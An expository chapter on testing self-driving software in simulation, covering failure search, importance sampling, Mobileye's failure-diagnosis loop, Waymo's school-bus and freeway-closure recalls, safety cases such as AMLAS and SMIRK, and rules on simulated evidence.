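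*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. This scene is easy to describe but too dangerous to stage with a real person. A crew can use a dummy, but it won't try to crawl out of the way, and a fleet's logs may hold a handful of real cases at best. Simulation is therefore the main source for such situations, even though engineers have very few real recordings to check it against.

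Engineers can script only the situations they have thought of. Real roads also produce situations they have not thought of, and a random sample of recordings lets them estimate what share of hazards is still missing. A simulator can produce unforeseen situations too, but in narrower ways. It may combine listed conditions that nobody had considered together, simulated road users that learn may find unscripted manoeuvres, and a world model may add an object that nobody requested. But searching a simulator that does not model ice will not find failures caused by ice.

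People can also overlook how software might fail in a familiar situation. American drivers learn to stop for school buses before they take their driving test, yet Waymo had to recall the software in about 3,000 cars in 2025 because the cars could drive past stopped school buses.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Suppose another car cuts in *g* metres ahead of the car under test, travelling *u* metres per second more slowly and holding that speed. The car under test reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It closes 0.5*u* metres before braking and *u*²/12 metres while braking, so the smallest gap between the cars is

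*g* − 0.5*u* − *u*²/12.

A negative value means a collision. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs 13.3 metres.

The simplest search is a grid. If engineers tested gaps at every 10 metres and closing speeds at every 5 metres per second, they would find the collision at 10 metres and 10 metres per second. But the software might also have a bug that makes it lose track of any car that appears between 21 and 23 metres ahead, where one sensor takes over from another. The grid has tests at 20 and 30 metres but nothing in between, so repeating it would never reveal the bug.

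Random sampling would find this bug. If the simulator draws gaps evenly between 0 and 100 metres, each run has a 2 percent chance of landing in the faulty band, and 150 runs have a 95 percent chance of landing there at least once. Adding factors that don't affect the bug makes a grid much larger but leaves these odds unchanged. Random sampling needs many more runs when a failure requires several conditions at once. If each of four factors has to fall in a particular tenth of its range, the chance per run is 1 in 10,000, and engineers need about 30,000 runs to be 95 percent sure of triggering the failure.

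An optimiser uses the result of each run to choose the next. If its score is the smallest gap between the cars, it might start with an initial gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, where the cars stay at least 35.4 metres apart. Raising the closing speed to 10 metres per second brings them within 26.7 metres. Reducing the initial gap to 30, 20 and then 10 metres produces a collision on the fifth run. The search skips the faulty band because the bug affects the score only in runs inside that band.

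An optimiser that searches for failures in simulation tends to find extreme cases, such as a slow car appearing one metre ahead, where no driver could avoid a crash. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Suppose one collision requires a slow response that happens once in 100 encounters and an independent turn that happens once in 1,000. Its probability is 1 in 100,000, so the search ranks it above a collision that requires a one-in-a-billion manoeuvre.

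A learned adversary is a neural network that controls another road user and is rewarded when the car under test crashes. Because it reacts to what the car does, it can brake just as the car begins to change lanes. It can also get the reward by ramming the car, so developers have to penalise behaviour that real drivers rarely show, or count only the crashes that the car could have avoided.

Each of these methods produces a list of failures. Some will be false alarms caused by errors in the simulator, and many may be variants of the same fault. Engineers can't tell from the length of the list how often the car would fail on the road.

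### From a list of failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling extends the weighting used for aircraft encounters to any test that makes dangerous events more common than they are in reality. Let *x* describe everything that happens in a run, with probability p(*x*) on the road and q(*x*) in the test. Let 1(fail) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(fail) = E_q[1(fail) · p(*x*)/q(*x*)],

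where E_q is the average over runs drawn from q. A run that the test makes 100 times too common thus counts for a hundredth as much. The formula requires q to give some chance to every possible run in which the car would fail.

Suppose an event occurs in one run in a million on the road (10⁻⁶), the test includes it in one run in 100 (10⁻²), and the car fails in a tenth of those runs. In 10,000 test runs, the event occurs about 100 times and the car fails about 10 times. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or 10⁻⁴, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 10⁻⁴/10,000 = 10⁻⁷. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about 100 million runs to see ten failures.

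Here too, more runs can't correct a wrong assumption about how often the event occurs. If it really occurs once in 100,000 runs, the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, ten times the estimate.

Engineers can use the estimate of 10⁻⁷ for the event they chose to study, but not for the car's overall failure rate. The other 9,900 runs show ordinary driving and each have a weight of about 1, so a single failure among them would add about 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, a thousand times its previous value. Even if none of them fails, the rule of three allows a failure rate in ordinary driving of up to about 3 in 10,000.

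The weights are harder to control in traffic simulations because each run contains many decisions, and its weight is the product of p/q for all of them. If a simulator changes the probabilities of 200 decisions, each by a random 10 percent up or down, the weights typically vary by a factor of four in either direction. A few heavily weighted runs then dominate the average. If the simulator changes the probabilities of only two decisions, the weights vary by about 15 percent.

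Feng, Sun and colleagues built a test around this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated vehicles mostly drove as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At the few moments when a manoeuvre could lead to a crash, a neural network made dangerous manoeuvres more likely, and the weights corrected the final crash rate for this.

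Training the network was difficult because only a few of the many moments in a run affect whether the car crashes. The researchers removed the moments without danger from the training data and joined the rest together, which is what "dense" in the title refers to. They then tested a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one while it responded to simulated traffic. They reported that their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would.

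That speed-up applies to crashes that begin with another driver's manoeuvre, because the network controls those manoeuvres. It doesn't help engineers measure how often a camera misses a pedestrian. Any error in the model of human driving also carries over into the crash rate.

Several of the same researchers later worked on TeraSim-World, which generates camera video that exposes image-based software to simulated hazards too. Companies have also expanded their use of simulation in training. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* describes combining large-scale simulation with reinforcement learning for rare situations, and Waymo says its automated critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles. Developers can combine faster simulation, which gets through ordinary miles sooner, with importance sampling, which reduces the number of miles needed.

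### What oversampled danger does to a trained model

Engineers usually also want to train on the dangerous cases they find. Suppose half of a network's training images show a hazard, but only one in 10,000 images on the road does. When the network outputs a 99 percent probability of a hazard, the true probability on the road is about 1 percent.

A detector might raise the alarm for 99 percent of hazards and 1 percent of harmless images. In a million road images, 100 of which show hazards, it would detect 99 hazards and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. In a training set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless images, 99 alarms in 100 would be genuine.

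Engineers can correct a reported probability *P* by converting it to odds, *P*/(1 − *P*):

road odds = reported odds × (prior odds on the road)/(prior odds in training).

The prior odds are the odds of a hazard before anyone looks at the image. They are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9,999 on the road. A reported probability of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1 in training. On the road, those odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1 percent.

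A small corrected probability can still justify braking. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.1 percent. In this example, that threshold corresponds to a reported probability of about 91 percent. A car that braked whenever the reported probability exceeded 0.1 percent would brake for nothing far too often, the ghost braking that SMIRK's designers had to guard against.

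Correcting the prior odds assumes that the network's probabilities were accurate for the training mixture and that hazards look the same on the road as in training. If the network recognised simulated hazards partly by their sharp edges, it will also misjudge the evidence in road images, and changing the prior odds won't fix that.

Engineers could instead use importance sampling, multiplying each training example's loss by p/q, the ratio of its frequency on the road to its frequency in the training data. The network would then learn probabilities suited to the road, but rare hazards would again have almost no influence on training. Correcting the predicted odds of a hazard after training keeps the benefit of the extra examples. A network that outputs a path has no hazard probability to correct, so engineers have to test separately whether training among reckless drivers has made it drive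 too cautiously in ordinary traffic.

### Mobileye's loop from real failures to simulated variants

In *Diagnosing the long tail* (May 2026), Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a way to choose which dangers to add. One tool, Meteor, looks for patterns of failure in recordings, and another, Genario, generates simulated variations of those patterns.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who work at Mobileye, argue that collecting more driving data is too slow on its own. They assume that error falls in proportion to *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of examples, and that α is about 0.1. Reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would then take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They derive the exponent from a model in which the *i*-th most common scenario has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), which gives

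α = (β − 1)/(2β).

With β at 1.25, α is 0.1. The conclusion is very sensitive to α. An α of 0.5 would require only 10⁸ times as much data, though even that is far more than a large fleet could add.

The derivation also depends on ambiguity in driving data. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* explains that a driver often has several safe choices, but a recording shows only one of them. Each example therefore gives the network a noisy training signal, and a rare scenario has only a handful of examples to average out the noise.

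Because fixing a rare failure hardly changes the average loss, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to look instead for

min over θ of max over *s* of E[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from G(*s*).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *s* is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", G(*s*) supplies variations of it, and ℓ is the loss on an example *x* with label *y*. Training concentrates on the scenario with the highest average loss rather than on the worst single example, because that example might just have a wrong label.

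In practice, the loop works as follows:

1. Meteor examines a failure of the current model and proposes a cause. In one published example, the model seems to need to see a head, torso and legs, and gives too little weight to people whose legs or head are hidden.
2. It writes search queries that should find more such cases, including "Partial pedestrian body" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the queries on Mobileye's recordings, where an AI model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored its rarity, visibility and complexity.
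4. It tests the current model on the clips it finds. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the proposed cause and adds examples to the training data.
5. When there are too few real examples, Genario generates more, with different obstacles, road layouts, lighting and weather.

The loop takes the first example of a failure from a real recording, so nobody has to imagine it, and then uses simulation to vary it. Step 4 also tests the explanation on other real recordings before training on it, which guards against building many variations of a freak event.

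But Meteor has to detect the failure first. It starts from cases where the model's output disagrees with the training label. Labels for distant or partly hidden pedestrians are often missing, and if the model misses the pedestrian too, there may be no disagreement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that Meteor can name. A fault that depends on an exact delay between two sensors could recur constantly without fitting any description that someone would search for.

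Mobileye also sets aside "black swans", which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. This makes sense for training, because there is little to learn from a combination that won't recur. But these events still add to the risk of driving, and if there are enough different kinds, a car could meet one fairly often without meeting the same one twice.

Another drawback of the worst-case objective is that it gives a scenario that occurs once in a billion miles the same priority in training as one that occurs every day, so someone has to decide which scenarios to include. A network trained this way will also need its probabilities corrected to match how often events occur in real driving. Mobileye's two accounts of the tools explain the method clearly but don't report how much either tool reduced any error rate, so the case for them is so far based on reasoning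 rather than measured results.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo says closed-loop simulation lets it "discover and test some of the rarest events" before its cars encounter them on the road, but the failures behind its recent recalls involved more ordinary events.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or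 another priority vehicle, and move the car forward to clear the path.

Waymo's engineers had therefore thought about school buses. According to the filing, the older features had caused no such behaviour before the August release, so a car could have passed a school-bus test in July and failed the same test in September. A set of scenarios covers a danger only if engineers rerun the relevant tests whenever the software changes. The filing does not specify which tests the August release had passed or whether any were run in simulation.

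Real-world monitoring revealed that Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The regulator had only that one report, but it judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

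*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, which recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. The district's count of Waymo violations from these cameras can't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than people, because that depends on how often each met a stopped bus. But the 7,000 passes do point to a risk of training on ordinary traffic, since a network that imitates human drivers would have plenty of examples of this mistake to copy.

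Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. The district complained of five violations after 5 November, although some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. At one trial per car every ten minutes, that would have made 48 trials, or about seven per bus. Seven trials can cover only a few combinations of distance, direction, light and surrounding traffic. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director.

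One later violation had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a query to the assistant about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

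The software had correctly stopped the car and identified the right question, but the remote assistant answered it wrongly. More images of buses might have raised the software's confidence enough to make the question unnecessary, but they would not have corrected the assistant's answer. A test that covers this failure has to include the remote assistant, with the video the assistant sees and the time available to reply.

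Some violations may also predate the fault that Waymo identified. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. The fault would not explain any that happened before 20 August.

The November update did not end the problem. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents when it asked Waymo to stop operating around school hours, according to a message from NHTSA to the company. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened a query into the vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update.

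The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA collected incidents for longer than that afterwards, so most of them could come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but part of that period fell in the school holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

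### Freeway closures

Road construction is also a familiar danger, and engineers searched specifically for construction zones when they assembled Waymo's public dataset of unusual driving. Waymo's cars still drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

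On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may have combined: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More images of cones could help with recognition but would help less with setting priorities, which engineers have to test in closed loop with a lane closure and another hazard present together.

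The incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area would both belong under "construction closure" in a list of scenarios, but the cars entered the closures in different ways. With a category this broad, an engineer could test closed ramps and mark it as covered without knowing whether a car would stay out of a coned-off lane next to its own. The filing doesn't describe Waymo's list or its simulations, so it isn't evidence that the company made this mistake.

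Waymo's June remedy improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities and made it slow down when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's reasons included three cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 and another car apparently trying to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. The department noted that these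 incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May events.

The June measures therefore did not prevent further entries into closed lanes, but these entries don't prove that the same fault remained. The June recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall of 4,488 vehicles covers the fifth and sixth. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the latest incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. Meanwhile, the company had halted freeway driving nationwide.

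Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, after finishing the software update on 6 November. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer and the car was involved in a collision. Engineers can easily simulate an officer directing traffic or a passing lorry, but a test for this failure needs something like the lorry to hide the officer after the officer has directed the car. They could start from the real collision and vary when the officer disappears and for how long, much as Mobileye proposes to do with its failures.

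### What the injury-crash comparison covers

Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and Rivers cites another Waymo figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Both figures are compatible with the recalls because they count crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions from the bus fault it recalled in 2025 or from the closed-lane events behind the November 2026 recall. The published comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides no direct evidence about freeway closures.

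The comparison is strong evidence about the overall danger of Waymo's cars on the streets it covers, but much weaker evidence about any particular danger that seldom injures anyone. If each entry into a closed lane had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, 11 independent entries would pass without an injury about 90 percent of the time. Even a risk of 1 in 5 per entry would leave about a 9 percent chance of no injuries. Engineers who wait for injuries to appear in crash statistics would therefore learn about this failure much later than engineers who count every entry.

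## What a safety case must show about its data

Injury statistics come too late to help anyone decide whether to release a new system. Before release, developers can instead make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned component, part of that argument has to be about data, because the training examples serve as the component's specification.

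Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These safety cases consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a crash during testing. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. For example, if a simulator's rain doesn't affect its virtual lidar, a thousand safe simulated drives in rain are not evidence that the car is safe in rain, but the flaw doesn't show that the car is dangerous. Most objections to simulated data are undercutting defeaters.

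### From a hazard to a dataset

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, leads from hazards to data requirements and then to tests. Their pedestrian examples show the steps:

1. Engineers start from a requirement on the system. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. They translate this into something they can measure in a network, such as detecting people with at least 93 percent accuracy, whatever their pose.
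3. They derive requirements for the data. If positions must be right to within 50 centimetres, the labels need a definition of "position", for example the part of the body closest to the road. If pose must not matter, the data needs many poses.
4. They collect or generate the data, log their decisions, check the result against the requirements and justify any shortfall.
5. They train the model, and people independent of the developers test it on data the developers have not seen. Engineers then test it again inside the complete system.

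The data part of the argument must support two claims, that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the data meets them. Either claim can fail while the other holds. For example, a dataset can fully satisfy a requirement for daylight images, but that requirement is inadequate if the car will also drive at night. Hawkins and colleagues add that data alone can never guarantee a safe model, so the tests need a separate argument.

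Developers who use a simulator have to identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the simulator itself might need separate approval, as some software tools do in aviation. If the tests don't run on the real system, the safety case also needs a claim that the test environment is sufficiently representative of real operation. AMLAS includes that claim but doesn't develop it, so developers have to find their own way to support it.

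### When a simulator replaces the dataset

A program that learns by trial and error has no fixed dataset to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to this case (AMLAS-RL). Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. The four data properties become requirements on the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the deployed sensors (relevance). The plan must make the program explore widely and revisit situations where necessary (balance).

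The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, collide in no more than 10 percent and never spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal 60.8 percent of the time. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. It spent an average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones, but some missions could still have exceeded 20.

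The verification team also ran 250 targeted trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6 percent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both requirements, and the researchers advise revising the plans. But training and verification both took place in the simulator Safety-Gymnasium, which the researchers treat as a perfect model of the vehicle and its surroundings. They leave using a physical robot, and working out how to gather evidence across the fidelity gap, to future work.

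### SMIRK's argument about its data

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, the emergency braking system, and published all 34 pieces of evidence the method requires. SMIRK runs in the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road on a clear day with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car drives at up to 70 km/h.

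The researchers argued for each data property in a different way:

- For relevance, they reviewed the scripts that generated the images and inspected a sample of the output.
- For completeness, they plotted the pedestrians' distances, their positions in the image and the shapes of the boxes around them. The distances covered the required range.
- For balance, they compared the figures with Swedish accident records. Men make up 57 percent of pedestrians killed and 50 percent of SMIRK's data. The researchers raised the share of women from 31 to 37.5 percent for the sake of fairness.
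- For accuracy, they relied on the simulator, which knows where it drew each pedestrian, and again checked a sample.

Only the argument for balance refers to anything outside the simulator, and it relies on a single figure of a boy to represent all children in Sweden. The argument for relevance is close to circular. Borg and colleagues defined who might be on the road by using the simulator's catalogue of figures instead of observing traffic, so their data was almost certain to match that definition. This is legitimate for a system that will only run in that simulator. For a real car, they would have to show that the figures represent actual pedestrians.

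Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table compares the detector's results with and without the anomaly check, the second network that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
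| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. For the last row, however, they apply a limit of 3 percent, and SMIRK fails the requirement as written, which is that 99 percent of sequences must pass.

The anomaly check causes that failure. It rejected every simulated cube and pyramid, as intended, but also 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. Of these, 2,546 showed the construction worker, according to the published breakdown by type of pedestrian. His clothing is a likely reason, since the training data contained only people in casual or business clothes.

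All these rejections happened within 50 metres. The scripts put each of the three verification figures through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images at that range should show the worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 8 percent of his images, above the 7 percent limit that it meets on average. That percentage may understate the consequences, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

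Tests of the complete system didn't reveal this problem. The worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked in time in all four. But a system that failed half the time would pass all four tests one time in 16.

SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios, yet the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car struck her at almost its initial speed of 16 metres per second. Both runs met the test's criterion that SMIRK should start to brake.

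Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations and say they cover every pair of settings. They can't, because the six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. The only scenario with a pedestrian heading straight for the car is the one that ended at 16 metres per second.

The researchers published the whole safety case for SMIRK, so outsiders can find gaps in it. They also acknowledge that little of it would carry over to a real road. All simulated pedestrians share one radar signature, and all geometric shapes share a simpler one, so the system tests might have turned out differently with realistic radar. The researchers expect the requirements to hold for a real car, but they expect the work on data and deployment to change the most. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

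### Training and testing in the same simulator

Hiding the verification images from the developers does not protect against flaws that those images share with the training images. Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of simulated pedestrians but only 90 percent of real ones. A test on 10,000 simulated images will put its success rate at 99 percent, give or take 0.2 points. Testing on a million simulated images shrinks the margin to 0.02 points, but the estimate is still 9 points too high for real pedestrians.

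The error is also likely to overstate the network's performance, because any habit the network learned from the simulator's flaws can raise its score in the test. If engineers trained the network on real images and tested it in simulation, the flaws could still distort the score, but the network could not have learned to exploit them.

A second simulator can reveal flaws in the first if it doesn't share them. Borg and colleagues found that nearly identical tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. Disagreement shows that at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both simulators may omit the same thing, such as a delay in the brakes.

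Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of tests that replaces the simulated parts with real ones step by step. Engineers can first run the software on the car's own computer with simulated surroundings, then drive the real car on a closed track, and finally test it on roads. Running the software on the car's computer could reveal a processing delay that the simulator omits, but engineers need real images to discover that the simulator's pedestrians are too easy to see.

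### Rules on training data and rules on simulated evidence

Rules on training data cover what a component learns from, while rules on simulated evidence cover what a developer may use to show an authority that the finished system is safe. The distinction matters because a detector trained on crude images can still work well, as domain randomisation showed, but a crude test can't establish that it does.

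The newest rules on simulated evidence come from the United Nations, whose forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles.

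Manufacturers must present a safety case and test their systems virtually, on a track and on real roads. UN News (2026) reports that the test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment, included in the text submitted for the June vote, that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

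The draft also required manufacturers to show that their track and road tests were credible, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. This is sensible because track tests also imitate real conditions, for example by using dummies in place of people. The draft set no single pass mark for performance, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Much will therefore depend on how authorities judge the evidence, and guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft when the forum voted.

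As adopted in 2022, European Union Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles requires authorities to assess a simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy means how well the simulation reproduces measured data, and fitness for purpose means how well it suits the particular driving system and operating domain. A simulator that is credible for motorway driving would therefore need a new assessment for city streets.

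The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in November 2023 on computational modelling in applications for medical devices. It recommends more validation when a decision relies more on the model and when a wrong decision could do more harm. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not standalone machine-learning models, so a simulator that is purely a neural network would fall outside it.

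Other documents cover training data. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, engineers specify, design, check and maintain a dataset much as they would software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for applicants to define the operating domain, show that their data is complete and representative, and keep the test data independent. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

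The UN credibility criteria apply to test environments, so a manufacturer could meet them without showing anything about the simulator that produced its training images. This is reasonable if the tests are independent of that simulator. If the same simulator was used for both training and testing, the credibility assessment has to include a specific check for flaws that the system could have learned to exploit.

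### Correcting simulated tests with paired real ones

Even a credible simulator will give a somewhat inaccurate failure rate. Engineers can estimate the error by running a random sample of scenarios both in simulation and in reality, then use that estimate to correct the failure rate from a much larger simulated test.

Suppose a car fails in 2.0 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired runs, it fails 8 times in reality (4.0 percent) and 5 times in simulation (2.5 percent). The simulator therefore understates the failure rate by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 3.5 percent. In general, let *S* be the failure rate in the large simulated test. For each of the *n* paired runs, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the car fails in reality and 0 if it passes, and let *s*ᵢ record the simulated result in the same way. Then

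corrected rate = *S* + (1/*n*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

The real runs alone would give 4.0 percent. The correction lowers this because simulated runs failed more often in the 200 paired scenarios than in the 10,000, which suggests that the paired scenarios happened to be slightly harder than average.

Whether 3.5 percent is a better estimate than 4.0 depends on whether the simulated and real failures occur in the same scenarios. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

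*S*(1 − *S*)/*N* + Var(*r* − *s*)/*n*,

where *N* is the number of runs in the large simulated test. With 10,000 runs, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the paired results disagree. The totals of 8 and 5 are compatible with anything from 3 disagreements to 13:

| Simulated failures that also occurred in reality | Paired runs that disagree | Standard error of the corrected rate |
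|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 0.87 points |
| 3 of 5 | 7 | 1.33 points |
| 2 of 5 | 9 | 1.50 points |
| 0 of 5 | 13 | 1.81 points |

The 200 real runs alone have a standard error of 1.39 points. The corrected rate is therefore more precise if at least three of the five simulated failures also occurred in reality. If all five did, it is about as precise as 500 real runs would be. If none did, the simulator fails in the wrong scenarios, and using it makes the estimate worse. Readers need more than the two failure rates to tell these cases apart, which is another reason to report all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures.

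With a large simulated test, the general condition is that the correlation between real and simulated results must exceed half the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one, σₛ/(2σᵣ), which is about 0.4 in this example. Engineers can also apply only part of the correction by adding λ(2.0 − 2.5) to the real rate of 4.0 percent, where λ is 1 for the full correction and 0 for none. The best λ is approximately the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If three of the five failures match, λ is about 0.56 and the estimate is 3.7 percent, with a standard error of about 1.24 points. If none match, λ is close to zero and the simulated results have almost no effect on the estimate.

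Even in the best case, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.2 percent. It is based on only three disagreements, and if the simulator were equally likely to err in either direction, all three would be in the same direction one time in four. The simulated test alone would give an interval of 1.7 to 2.3 percent, but that ignores the simulator's error.

The method works only if the paired scenarios are a random sample of those in the large test, or if engineers weight them to correct for how they were chosen. Picking the scenarios that are easiest to stage could hide the simulator's worst errors. Engineers also must not have used the paired runs to calibrate the simulator.

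Paired tests can't measure rare failures. Even if 200 pairs of simulated and real tests produced no disagreement, the rule of three would still allow the car to fail in reality but not in simulation in up to 1.5 percent of scenarios. That bound is useful for a system that fails a few times in a hundred difficult tests, but it is far too loose to show that a system meets a required failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers also can't run paired tests of scenarios that are too dangerous to stage.
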